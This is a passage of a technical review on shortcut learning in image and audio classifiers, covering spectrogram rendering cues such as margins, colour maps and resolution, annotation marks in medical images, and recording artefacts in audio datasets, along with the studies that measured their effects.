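Software can also draw marks inside the plot area, where cropping cannot remove them. *Improved Hypertension Risk Assessment with Photoplethysmographic Recordings Combining Deep Learning and Calibration* converts optical measurements of the pulse to scalograms, which are similar to spectrograms but use short wave-like functions called wavelets. The researchers added white lines to mark areas that the beginning and end of a recording might distort. With a given wavelet and image size, the position of these lines depends on the length of the recording, so they would differ between images only if the recorded segments had different lengths.

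### Colour range, colour map and resolution

*RF-Based Low-SNR Classification of UAVs Using Convolutional Neural Networks* assigns the coolest colour of the map to the weakest value and the warmest to the strongest. To reduce noise, it raises every value below a chosen cut-off to that cut-off, which leaves more of the colour map for the drone controller's signal. Choosing the cut-off by eye for each type of drone could add a spurious cue, because the background colour or the brightness of the signal might then vary with the class. Using a single cut-off for the whole dataset would avoid this.

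*ScaHybNet*, which classifies heart rhythms, scales its scalograms to a fixed intensity range before colouring them. *DL-QC-fNIRS*, which checks the quality of optical recordings of brain activity, normalises across all segments from the same measurement channel to keep the contrast consistent. This preserves differences in strength between a channel's segments, which may be useful for judging quality. In a task where each class came from a different channel, the same normalisation could give the classes different colour ranges.

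Colour maps can differ between batches in ways that people overlook. McLoughlin and colleagues describe both MATLAB's current default, parula, and Matplotlib's, viridis, as running from blue through green to yellow. But the lowest value is a clear blue in parula (RGB about 62, 38, 168) and a dark purple in viridis (68, 1, 84), so one pixel of silence is enough to tell which program drew a figure.

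Mixing colour maps also makes the colours harder to interpret. *Single channel speech enhancement by colored spectrograms* shows that a small network can recover a signal's strength from each pixel's red, green and blue values. That works when a colour always represents the same strength, but in a dataset with several colour maps, the same colour might represent a weak sound in some spectrograms and a strong one in others.

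Even without a shortcut, the choice of colour map can matter. The drone researchers report that a map spanning all the visible colours significantly increased their model's accuracy. Iyer and colleagues found almost no difference between colour and greyscale in their Parkinson's study. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.97 in colour and 0.96 in greyscale. Their network therefore did not need hue, but it could still have used any cue that survives conversion to grey, such as text.

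The gibbon researchers also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training images. Models trained on five altered copies of each image performed consistently well on recordings from new sites. These random changes should make small colour differences between batches less useful to a network, but the researchers did not test whether their models had relied on colour.

Resolution varies widely between studies. *Monitoring Zoo Elephant Rumble Activity Using Combined Seismic and Acoustic Data* uses images of 232 by 115 pixels at 30 dots per inch and reports that its networks performed best at that setting. *Deep Learning-Based Classification of Common Lung Sounds via Auto-Detected Respiratory Cycles* exports its images at 300 dots per inch. A 10-point label would be about 4 pixels high at 30 dots per inch and about 42 at 300. Changing only the dots per inch scales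 the text and the plot area equally, so images resized to a common input size differ only in sharpness. Changing the figure's size in inches does alter the layout, because the text keeps its physical size. For example, widening a figure from 6 to 12 inches halves the share of the width that a label takes up.

### What researchers did with the margins

The drone researchers removed all axes, ticks and labels, and they describe their preprocessing as a way to improve classification and reduce computation. They also recommend cropping to the relevant frequency band to save computation. They don't report that a model had learned to use the labels. Their final model's accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% depending on the amount of noise, but they give no figure for the same model with the axes left in.

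The gibbon researchers removed the axis labels but don't report testing a model on images that still had them. Removing this material was a sensible precaution in both studies and may also have saved pixels, but it isn't evidence that a network had learned a shortcut.

Other papers describe saved or plotted spectrograms without mentioning the margins. Iyer and colleagues drew theirs with the R function imagep, which adds a colour bar by default, and saved them as 600 by 600 pixel JPEGs. In describing the images, they do not mention removing the colour bar or the axes. All their recordings had the same length and sampling rate, so the axis labels should have been the same for both groups, but the numbers on any colour bar could still have differed.

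Iyer and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.97, while their best classifier using measured features of the same voices reached 0.73. They attribute the difference to the information that a spectrogram preserves about changes over time, which is plausible. But they also list as a limitation that it was difficult to identify which regions of the images the network used. The margin may therefore have contributed, although nothing in their results indicates that it did.

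León Du'Mottuchi and Creanza made their images of towhee songs with librosa and Matplotlib, and don't mention axes or margins when describing them. Their image network identified the species correctly 88% of the time. Four classifiers that used 16 measured features of the songs instead of images scored between 87% and 90%. If the images had contained an easy, perfectly reliable cue to the species, the image network should have scored close to 100%. It could still have used a weaker cue and scored 88%.

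Sanakkayala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Bearing Fault Prognosis Using Deep Learning Techniques*, used plotted spectrograms of vibrations from a machine bearing running until it failed. They don't mention removing margins either, but every recording lasted about one second and had the same sampling rate, so any axis labels should have been identical. The class labels are a bigger concern, because the researchers created them by automatically clustering the spectrogram images into two groups, then calling one normal and the other abnormal. A network later reproduced this division with 98.5% accuracy. If the colour range or another rendering setting had influenced the clusters, it would have become part of the labels, and an ordinary test could not have exposed it.

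Published figures aren't reliable evidence of whether a network's input included axes, which may have been added for readers or cropped out for the page. The gibbon paper notes in a caption that the images given to the model had no axis labels.

### The one comparison with and without labels

No published study appears to have compared the same network trained on the same spectrograms with and without their margins. Dixit, Heller and Donahue (2024) made the nearest measurement in *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers*. They showed spectrograms of 80 clips to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, and asked it to assign each clip to one of ten classes, such as rain, a dog or a helicopter. They gave it no example spectrograms. Random guessing would score 10%.

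The researchers' standard images had axis labels, added for clarity, but no colour bar. The researchers then changed one setting at a time.

| Images | Accuracy | Correct out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with axis labels | 27.50% | 22 |
| Without labels | 26.25% | 21 |
| With a colour bar | 23.75% | 19 |
| Magma colour map instead of viridis | 25.00% | 20 |
| Low resolution | 20.00% | 16 |
| Linear frequency axis instead of logarithmic | 35.00% | 28 |

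Removing the labels reduced the number of correct answers by one, and adding a colour bar reduced it by three. With 80 clips, the standard error of each accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so these differences could easily be chance. The frequency axis made a larger difference, though even that comparison is based on six clips.

More importantly, the experiment did not test for a shortcut. Dixit and colleagues did not train GPT-4o on these images, so it could not learn a correlation between their margins and the classes. The axis labels should also have been much the same for every class, because all the clips were five seconds long and the researchers converted them to the same sampling rate. The result suggests that uninformative labels neither help nor harm this model much, but it does not show what would happen with a network trained on figures whose labels differ between classes.

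A direct comparison would also have to keep the plot area the same size. If researchers crop a default Matplotlib figure to the plot area and resize it back to 224 by 224 pixels, the spectrogram occupies about 1.7 times as many pixels as before, so any change in accuracy could come from the finer detail instead of the missing labels. Painting the margin white in every image would remove the labels without moving or enlarging the plot area.

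## Written marks and tags as shortcuts in photographs and medical images

Researchers have measured how written marks on photographs and medical scans affect classifiers, but they haven't done the same for spectrogram plots. Photographers stamp their names on pictures, and hospital staff add letters, labels and measuring lines to scans. Like the title or tick labels on a spectrogram plot, these marks have sharp edges, cover few pixels and aren't part of what the network should recognise.

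### A tag on pictures of horses

The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) reports that Sebastian Lapuschkin's group found a watermark in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures. A classifier had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a horse, and it failed when the group removed the watermark.

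A rule based only on the watermark would miss four out of five horse images, so the classifier presumably learned the watermark alongside other features. Titles could likewise influence a classifier trained on spectrograms, even if only a minority of the figures had one.

Liznerski and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an anomaly detector they trained to flag horses as unusual among ImageNet photographs. They examined heat maps marking the parts of each image that an explanation method identified as the basis for the detector's decision. The heat maps highlighted the watermark more than the horse in some pictures, and bars and fences in others. The researchers don't report retesting the detector with the watermarks removed, so this is weaker evidence than the failure that Lapuschkin's group observed.

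### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Radiographers often place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, and the tokens can differ between hospitals. If some hospitals have more sick patients than others, a network can identify the hospital from the token and use that to guess the diagnosis.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these images, 34.2% from Mount Sinai were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH test images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

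A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of its apparent skill on the pooled set therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

To test this explanation, the researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

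| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled test images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the network performed equally well on images from familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The pooled score rose as the hospital became more predictive. In the two most uneven sets, sorting by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, slightly better than the network trained on balanced data achieved by detecting pneumonia. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the rise in the pooled score, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

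This experiment shows that the network relied on the hospital, but not that it relied on the tokens specifically. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and heat maps showed that the tokens contributed strongly to its predictions. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that differences in equipment, processing or image compression made this possible. Some of these regions may have reflected a token elsewhere in the image, because the last layers of a deep network combine information from a wide area. Even so, covering the tokens would probably not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital.

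Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell emergency-department images from ward images with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images carried distinctive text and were stored with inverted brightness, so air looked white. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand. A similar case in a spectrogram dataset would be one class having a different colour map and a different title.

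### Swapping the markers in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their X-rays of infected patients came from a collection that included figures cropped from scientific papers, some with arrows and other annotations, and their X-rays of uninfected patients came from the NIH.

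They also built a second dataset from hospitals in a single region, expecting it to contain fewer spurious correlations. Both detectors did almost perfectly on new images from their own sources, but on images from the other dataset the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one detector and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, did not reduce the gap.

Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, so the researchers swapped these markers between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The detector's output for the infected patient fell from 10.00 to 4.37 on a log-odds scale, reducing the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the detector relied on the markers, because only a small part of the image changed.

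The detector still classified the patient as infected, however, because log odds of 4.37 correspond to a probability of about 98.8%. It must have been using other features too, which could have been genuine signs of disease, further shortcuts or both. A test that counted only changed diagnoses would have missed the marker's effect on this image.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn against trusting a test just because it uses data from a new hospital. Some spurious correlations may hold there too, so part of the remaining 0.70 or 0.76 could still come from shortcuts.

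### Labels on arm X-rays and marks on skin

Training a network only on the labels that appear in X-rays can show how well those labels predict whether an X-ray is abnormal. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes how Paul Yi and colleagues trained three networks to separate normal from abnormal images, using 40,561 X-rays of hands, wrists and other parts of the arm. One received the original X-rays, one received X-rays with black boxes over the labels, and one received only the labels.

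The network given only the labels reached an AUC of 0.638, well above chance, so some labels were more common on abnormal images. The AUC was 0.844 with the original images and 0.857 with the labels covered. A radiologist reviewed heat maps for 500 test images and judged that they focused on the labels in 89% of cases with the original images, and on bones and other anatomy in 91% of cases with the labels covered.

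Covering the labels therefore did no harm and may have helped slightly. But the networks were trained separately, so their scores don't show how often the first network would have changed its answer if someone had covered the labels after training. The heat maps suggest that it used the labels heavily, but a network trained without them had at least as high an AUC, which suggests that they weren't especially helpful.

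For spectrogram figures, the counterpart of the label-only network is a network trained on the plot margins, with the plot area painted over. If this network beats chance, the margins contain information about the class.

Skin images have a similar problem, because doctors often draw around a suspicious mole or place a ruler beside it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which adding pen marks to images of skin could reverse a network's diagnosis. This is more convincing evidence that the marks affect the diagnosis than a comparison of marked and unmarked moles, which might differ in other ways.

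Their own experiments concern chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network trained on 24,000 X-rays detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.85 when all the affected patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from a different institution, the scores were 0.81 and 0.66. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so this correlation persists in new data, unlike one based on a single hospital's lettering. The researchers also mention a similar preliminary result for mammograms, where the cue was text naming the view, but give no figures.

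### Text and measuring marks in fetal ultrasound

Ultrasound scans often have text and measuring marks on top of the image, as annotated plots do. To estimate a fetus's weight, a sonographer looks for standard planes, which are cross-sections of the head, abdomen and femur (thigh bone) suitable for measuring. The sonographer then adds text and calipers, the marks that define the distance to measure. Both the text and the arrangement of the calipers can indicate which plane the image shows.

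In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify scans as head, abdomen, femur or other. All 2,830 training images had marks. They tested the network on 423 new images with marks and 391 without. Both test sets came from the same national screening programme and had almost the same mix of classes. Across ten repetitions with resampled training data, accuracy averaged 97.0% on the marked images and 85.6% on the unmarked ones.

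Lower image quality could also explain the drop, along with the missing marks. Sonographers put marks on the images they have chosen for measuring, so the unmarked images tend to be worse. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, head images averaged 3.8 with marks and 2.9 without, and the abdomen and femur images showed a similar difference.

To separate the two explanations, Mikolaj and colleagues removed the marks from the training images and trained new networks. Their simpler methods located the marks by colour, because the text and calipers on the scan were always yellow, and then filled the gaps in one of four ways:

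- Black boxes covered each group of marked pixels.
- Random noise replaced the marked pixels, with its average brightness taken from the pixels around them.
- Bilinear interpolation blended values from the edges of the gap.
- Fast marching filled the gap from its edges inwards, using nearby pixels.

They also trained two neural networks to redraw the images without marks. One was a U-Net, which turns one image into another, and the other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that look real. All accuracies below are percentages.

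| Treatment of the training images | Marked test images | Unmarked test images | Unmarked images from another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks left in | 97.0 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| Black boxes | 96.3 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| Random noise | 95.8 | 92.9 | 80.6 |
| Bilinear interpolation | 96.1 | 93.7 | 80.3 |
| Fast marching | 96.7 | 93.8 | 80.8 |
| GAN | 95.9 | 92.7 | 80.4 |
| U-Net | 96.5 | 93.8 | 79.4 |

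The best cleaning methods raised accuracy on unmarked images by about 8 points. The quality of those test images had not changed, so marks in the training data probably caused about 8 points of the original 11-point difference. Lower image quality or traces of the marks left after cleaning could explain the remaining 3.

Black boxes did worst. They hide the words, but each box still shows the mark's position and size, which a network can use to infer the plane. Covering each tick label in a spectrogram figure with a box fitted to it would cause the same problem, because "20000" needs a wider box than "8000". Covering the whole margin with the same block in every figure would avoid this.

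Fast marching, which needs no training, did as well as the U-Net. The researchers suggest that neural networks lose some of their advantage because they redraw the whole image, while the simple methods change only the marked pixels.

None of the methods helped on 9,056 images from another country, even though those images had no marks. Unlike the domestic test sets, that dataset included scans from the second trimester as well as the third, and 47% of its images belonged to the "other" class, compared with about 10% in the domestic sets. Most of the errors may have been unrelated to the marks.

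The researchers also tried a training set in which 23% of the images had no marks. Without cleaning, this raised accuracy on unmarked domestic images only from 85.6% to 87.4%, while cleaning raised it to as much as 94.7%. Including a minority of unmarked images was therefore not enough to stop the network from depending on the marks. On the foreign images, however, networks trained on the uncleaned mixture scored 84.7%, and those trained on the cleaned versions scored between 80.9% and 83.1%. These differences are small and mostly within the variation between runs, but they give no evidence that removing the marks made the classifier more useful abroad.

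### The same scan with and without its marks

Testing one image in both versions avoids the problem of unequal quality. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, did this for segmentation, in which a network outlines each organ instead of naming the view. They measured success with the Dice coefficient. For an outline enclosing area A and a doctor's outline enclosing area B, it is

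$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

A value of 100% means that the outlines coincide, and 0% means that they do not overlap. The researchers split 3,775 marked scans into training, validation and test sets and trained a network. They then tested it on the original test images and on copies with the marks inpainted (filled in from the surrounding pixels).

| View | Dice with marks | Dice with marks removed |
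|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Femur | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% |

The drops are smaller than in the classification study, as one might expect, since a caption can identify an organ without showing where its edge is. Inpainting may also have contributed to the drops, because it leaves textures the network had never seen.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using 110 screen recordings of real examinations. In each recording, the sonographer froze the picture and then added text and calipers, which gave the same scan with and without marks, without any editing. The network's outlines changed as the marks appeared, although the anatomy was identical. For head scans, the outlines from the start and end of the marking process had an average Dice coefficient of 89.1%. With a network trained on images without marks, the average was 98.4%.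 For the cervix, with only ten recordings, it rose from 82.4% to 97.0%.

These percentages compare the network's outlines with each other rather than with a doctor's, so they measure how stable the outlines are, not how correct. They do show that the marks themselves changed the output.

The same paper describes how convolutional networks can use position near the edge of an image, although simple accounts of convolution rule this out. These networks usually add a border of zeros before applying their filters, which gives pixels near the edge a recognisable pattern. A network trained on photographs with skin lesions in the middle learned to treat the edge as background and missed lesions there, but one trained on off-centre crops did not. Titles and axis labels also sit near the edge, so a convolutional network may be able to use their position as well as their shape.

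### An attention head that picks out printed text

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines the inside of the network, whereas the experiments described so far changed an image and observed the output. Its main model is ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches. The model has 144 attention heads, each of which computes how much information to take from every patch.

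On an X-ray with "D CLINO" printed in the top left corner, one attention head placed 0.346 of its attention on a single patch containing the text, compared with 0.0051 per patch if attention were spread evenly. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, the same head placed more than twice as much attention on the top left corner as on the centre. Two related transformers also had heads that attended more to the corner in most of the images.

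This model was trained on ImageNet photographs and never on a diagnostic task, so its response to the text cannot be a diagnostic shortcut. The result still matters for spectrogram classifiers because many of them start from networks pretrained on photographs. Such a network may already contain a component that responds to small print in a corner, which would make a spectrogram's title easy to use from the first step of training.

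The head seems to respond more to contrast than to writing. Covering the corner with a flat grey square increased the head's attention to it. Filling the corner with plausible texture instead reduced attention there in 158 of the 200 images. In at least 35 of those, the head had not favoured the corner to begin with.

To see whether the head affected diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled it in a similar transformer that had been trained further on chest X-rays. The predicted label changed in 10 of 200 images. The changes were no more common where the head had favoured the corner (6 of 123) than elsewhere (4 of 77). Disabling two more heads as well changed about 10% of the labels, and these changes were also no more common in images with corner attention. In a second classifier, disabling the single head changed one label in 200.

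The researchers conclude that the network stores information about the text in many components, so that the others compensate when a few are missing. This is possible, but the same results would appear if the classifiers hardly used the text. They could have distinguished between these explanations by erasing the text and checking whether the diagnoses changed, but they report only how erasing it affected attention.

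Their claim that behavioural testing cannot detect this kind of dependence is too strong, because DeGrave and colleagues detected dependence on a printed marker by changing the image and observing the output. Disabling a few heads did not reveal any dependence, but there may have been none to detect.

### From clinical marks to plot margins

Given the medical results, a network would probably use informative text in a spectrogram figure. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, the same input size as in the Matplotlib example, and the corner markers still helped the network recognise the hospital. But the size of the effect in ultrasound is a better guide to the effect of titles than to that of tick labels. Sonographers type a label after identifying the plane, so the text nearly gives the answer, as a title with the class name would. Tick labels are at most indirect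 clues to the class.

Clinics and photographers added their marks before any researcher saw the images, whereas the researcher's own code usually creates the margin around a spectrogram plot. Anyone who still has the spectrogram arrays can redraw every figure without a margin instead of inpainting it. They can also draw the same array with and without the margin while keeping the plot area identical. Lin and colleagues needed recordings of live examinations to get such a clean comparison.

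Finished spectrogram pictures collected from papers or websites may include arrows and labels drawn over the sound itself, like the annotated X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues took from publications. Mikolaj and colleagues could find the marks on their scans by looking for yellow because the scans were essentially grey. On a spectrogram drawn with the viridis colour map, yellow represents the loudest sounds, so the same filter would erase part of the signal the model needs for its task.

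## Audits that found recording artefacts in audio datasets

Cropping does not remove recording artefacts, because they are part of the sound. Several researchers have audited audio datasets for them, usually by giving a classifier only the part of a recording that should be uninformative, or by altering that part and checking whether the predictions change. Most of the classifiers took waveforms or lists of acoustic measurements as input, so the audits are better evidence of what the recordings contain than of what an image network would do with it.

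### What the artefacts look like

A device or program that discards high frequencies leaves a dark band with a straight lower edge across the top of the spectrogram. If a recording sampled at 44.1 kilohertz contains nothing above 18 kilohertz, the band fills the top 18% of a linear frequency axis, or about 41 of 224 pixels. On the mel scale it fills less than 6%. Lung-sound data have these blank bands because the recordings come from different devices. A network can use the band to guess the diagnosis if clinics used one device more often for patients with a particular disease.

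In a spectrogram, silence at the start of a recording appears as a dark strip on the left. Half a second of silence in a five-second clip takes up a tenth of the image's width.

A louder steady background, or raised noise floor, makes the whole plot area paler, and electrical hum adds thin horizontal lines. Dividing each spectrogram by its own maximum doesn't hide the noise, because the gap between the loudest sound and the background stays the same.

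Energy below 20 hertz is the hardest to see in a spectrogram, and people can't hear it either. With a window of 2,048 samples at 22,050 samples per second, it occupies two of the 1,025 frequency rows. Shrinking the image to a height of 224 pixels squeezes those two rows into less than half a pixel at the bottom edge.

### Music classifiers and inaudible sound

Bob Sturm, who studies music classification, calls a system a "horse" if it appears to recognise something musical but relies on irrelevant characteristics. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014) tests three leading systems by changing things that shouldn't affect their answers and checking whether the answers change, much as Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans.

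In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) examined a classifier that sorts ballroom music into six dances, such as waltz and tango. It was built with the algorithms that had won a 2013 contest in recognising Latin genres. Its features mainly describe tempo and rhythm, because they compare ten seconds of music with delayed copies of itself to show how quickly the sound repeats. Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen reported in *El Caballo Viejo* that slightly speeding up or slowing down the music greatly affected the performance of systems like this one.

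The most detailed audit concerns GTZAN, a widely used collection of 30-second excerpts in ten music genres. *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) investigated why certain classifiers based on the scattering transform did so well on it. The transform measures the energy in 85 frequency bands, 12 of which lie below 20 hertz, and then, in further layers, how that energy fluctuates.

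The researchers first divided the recordings at random into training and test sets. They then made a cleaner split by removing 70 repeated or distorted recordings and keeping each artist's music in only one of the two sets. Finally, they filtered the test recordings to reduce the power of all frequencies below 20 hertz by a factor of at least 1,000. They could not hear any difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions. The classifiers had been trained on unfiltered recordings. Accuracies are percentages, and guessing would score 10%.

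| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Clean split | Clean split, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 |

The filter changed nothing that a listener could use, so the drops in performance show that the classifiers relied on inaudible sound. The drops probably overstate how much the classifiers needed that sound. After filtering, values in the lowest bands were much smaller than in the training recordings, and a classifier can make errors on such unfamiliar input even when plenty of useful information remains.

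A decision tree given only the 12 bands below 20 hertz reached 60.4% on the random split and 22.5% on the clean split. Much of the predictive value of these inaudible frequencies therefore probably came from identifying repeated recordings or artists from the training data.

The same overlap appears in a calculation that Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019) proposed in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*. It compares the sum of the losses from removing two cues separately with the loss from removing both. For the two-layer features, the loss was 21.5 points with the clean split and 37.2 with the filter, a sum of 58.7, but only 43.5 with both together. The comparison is rough because the clean split changed the training recordings as well as the test recordings, a weakness of such splits described in the 2019 paper.

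An ordinary spectrogram would represent inaudible sound in less detail than these features did. Even the mel spectrogram in the table used 740-millisecond frames, long enough to separate frequencies about 1.4 hertz apart. The 93-millisecond frames common in music work lose most of that detail, though a strong rumble would still brighten the lowest row.

Audible properties such as tuning can also be irrelevant to a classification task. Retuning an instrument moves every line in its spectrogram slightly up or down. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings to test whether a genre classifier depended on tuning, and they report a potential dependence.

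### Silence before the voice

The ASVspoof challenges provide recordings for training detectors of spoofed speech, meaning speech that a computer has synthesised or converted from another voice. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that the genuine recordings in the 2019 and 2021 data tended to have much longer silences at the beginning and end than the spoofed ones.

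Models that received only the length of the opening silence in the 2019 data, and so had no information about what the voice sounds like, told fake recordings from genuine ones with up to 85% accuracy and an equal error rate of 15.1%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects.

The researchers also trained RawNet2, an established detector that takes the waveform as input. Its equal error rate was 3.6% with the silences left in and 15.5% with them trimmed. After trimming, it was about as accurate as a rule that measures only silence. But some of the lost accuracy may have come from legitimate evidence, since trimming also removes any background noise that a synthesiser failed to imitate.

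*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general way to audit such detectors. It uses a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that separates systematic influences from random variation, to analyse the score a detector gives each recording. The regression can show how a bias in the data moved the scores of each class, whereas an error rate measures how well the detector separates the two classes. The paper applies the method to spoofing detection and to speaker verification, the task of checking whether a voice belongs to the person claimed. Its framework includes deliberate changes to the data, such as those Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) made when they planted cues in ASVspoof recordings.

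### Background noise in clinical recordings

The Pitt corpus contains recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people describing the same picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used these recordings to train wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech. The inputs were the whole recording, the participant's speech alone, or the silences alone, joined end to end. They then repeated the experiment after reducing steady noise and equalising peak volume, and compared the results with those from Mandarin recordings of the same task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

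| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Silences only | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 |

The silences in the original Pitt recordings were enough for nearly perfect classification. Cleaning the audio reduced that accuracy to 63.1% without changing the length of the pauses. The drop therefore points to background noise or volume, rather than to a legitimate clue such as patients might give by pausing for longer. Cleaning barely changed the accuracy on whole Mandarin recordings, which suggests that it removes little useful speech information.

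In another of their tests, a network trained only on participants' speech classified 83.1% of the Pitt recordings correctly from the interviewer's voice alone. The same test on the Mandarin data gave 64.1%. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, but the gap between the datasets again suggests that the network could identify patients from the recording conditions.

Liu and colleagues show spectrograms of two randomly chosen silences, one from a patient and one from a healthy participant, and report that they could easily tell the two apart. They also cite an earlier classifier that reached 94.2% using log-mel spectrograms of unprocessed Pitt recordings. Audio-only classifiers scored between about 73% and 79% on two cleaned versions of the corpus. The earlier classifier's spectrograms contained the noise, but it used a different selection of recordings, so the comparison doesn't prove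 that it relied on the noise.

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other collections. They trained classifiers on two sets of acoustic measurements and on wav2vec embeddings (the numbers that wav2vec computes from a recording), not on spectrogram images. For each collection, they compared full recordings with the parts that speech-detection software marked as non-speech. The table gives the range of weighted F1 scores across the three kinds of input, where 1 means perfect classification.

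| Collection and task | Full recording | Non-speech only | Non-speech, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

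Jouaiti and Ma conclude that non-speech audio often did as well as full recordings across all the collections, but their figures for MDVR-KCL show full recordings doing much better with all three kinds of input. In DAIC-WOZ, a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so many of the results there show little ability to detect depression from any part of the recording.

TORGO gives stronger signs of an artefact, because models scored higher on non-speech than on full recordings with every kind of input. Dysarthria is a disorder of the muscles used in speech, so silence should reveal little about it. The score on non-speech was still 0.92 after the researchers equalised loudness, which had seemed a likely cause. Denoising lowered the scores, which suggests that background noise contributed to them. However, TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them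 contains three people.

The Neurovoz result is harder to explain, because the protocol used the same equipment and environment for every speaker. Some uncontrolled condition may have differed between the groups, or the software may have left breathing and faint speech in the supposed silence. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the researchers predicted where each recording took place. They succeeded, which shows that a room or its equipment can leave a recognisable trace, but not that any diagnosis depended on that trace.

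### Generated piano music and a ResNet-18

One audit did use an image network on spectrograms. In *Detecting AI-Generated Piano Music with a Spectrogram CNN* (2026), the independent researcher Bordovský trained a network to distinguish 39 piano tracks made with the music generator Suno from 42 human ones. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

He cut the tracks into three-second segments and turned them into 3,914 mel-spectrogram images. He put all the segments from each track into either the training set or the validation set, so the network could not score well by recognising a track from the training set. The validation set had 730 images from 17 tracks. He started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for ten epochs.

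Validation accuracy reached the mid-to-high 90s and occasionally 100%. Bordovský thought this was implausibly high for three seconds of piano and looked for differences between the generated tracks and the human recordings. The generated tracks were louder on average, with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.127 compared with 0.098, and their loudness varied less. They also had almost no energy above about 18 kHz, while the human recordings extended to 20 or 22 kHz.

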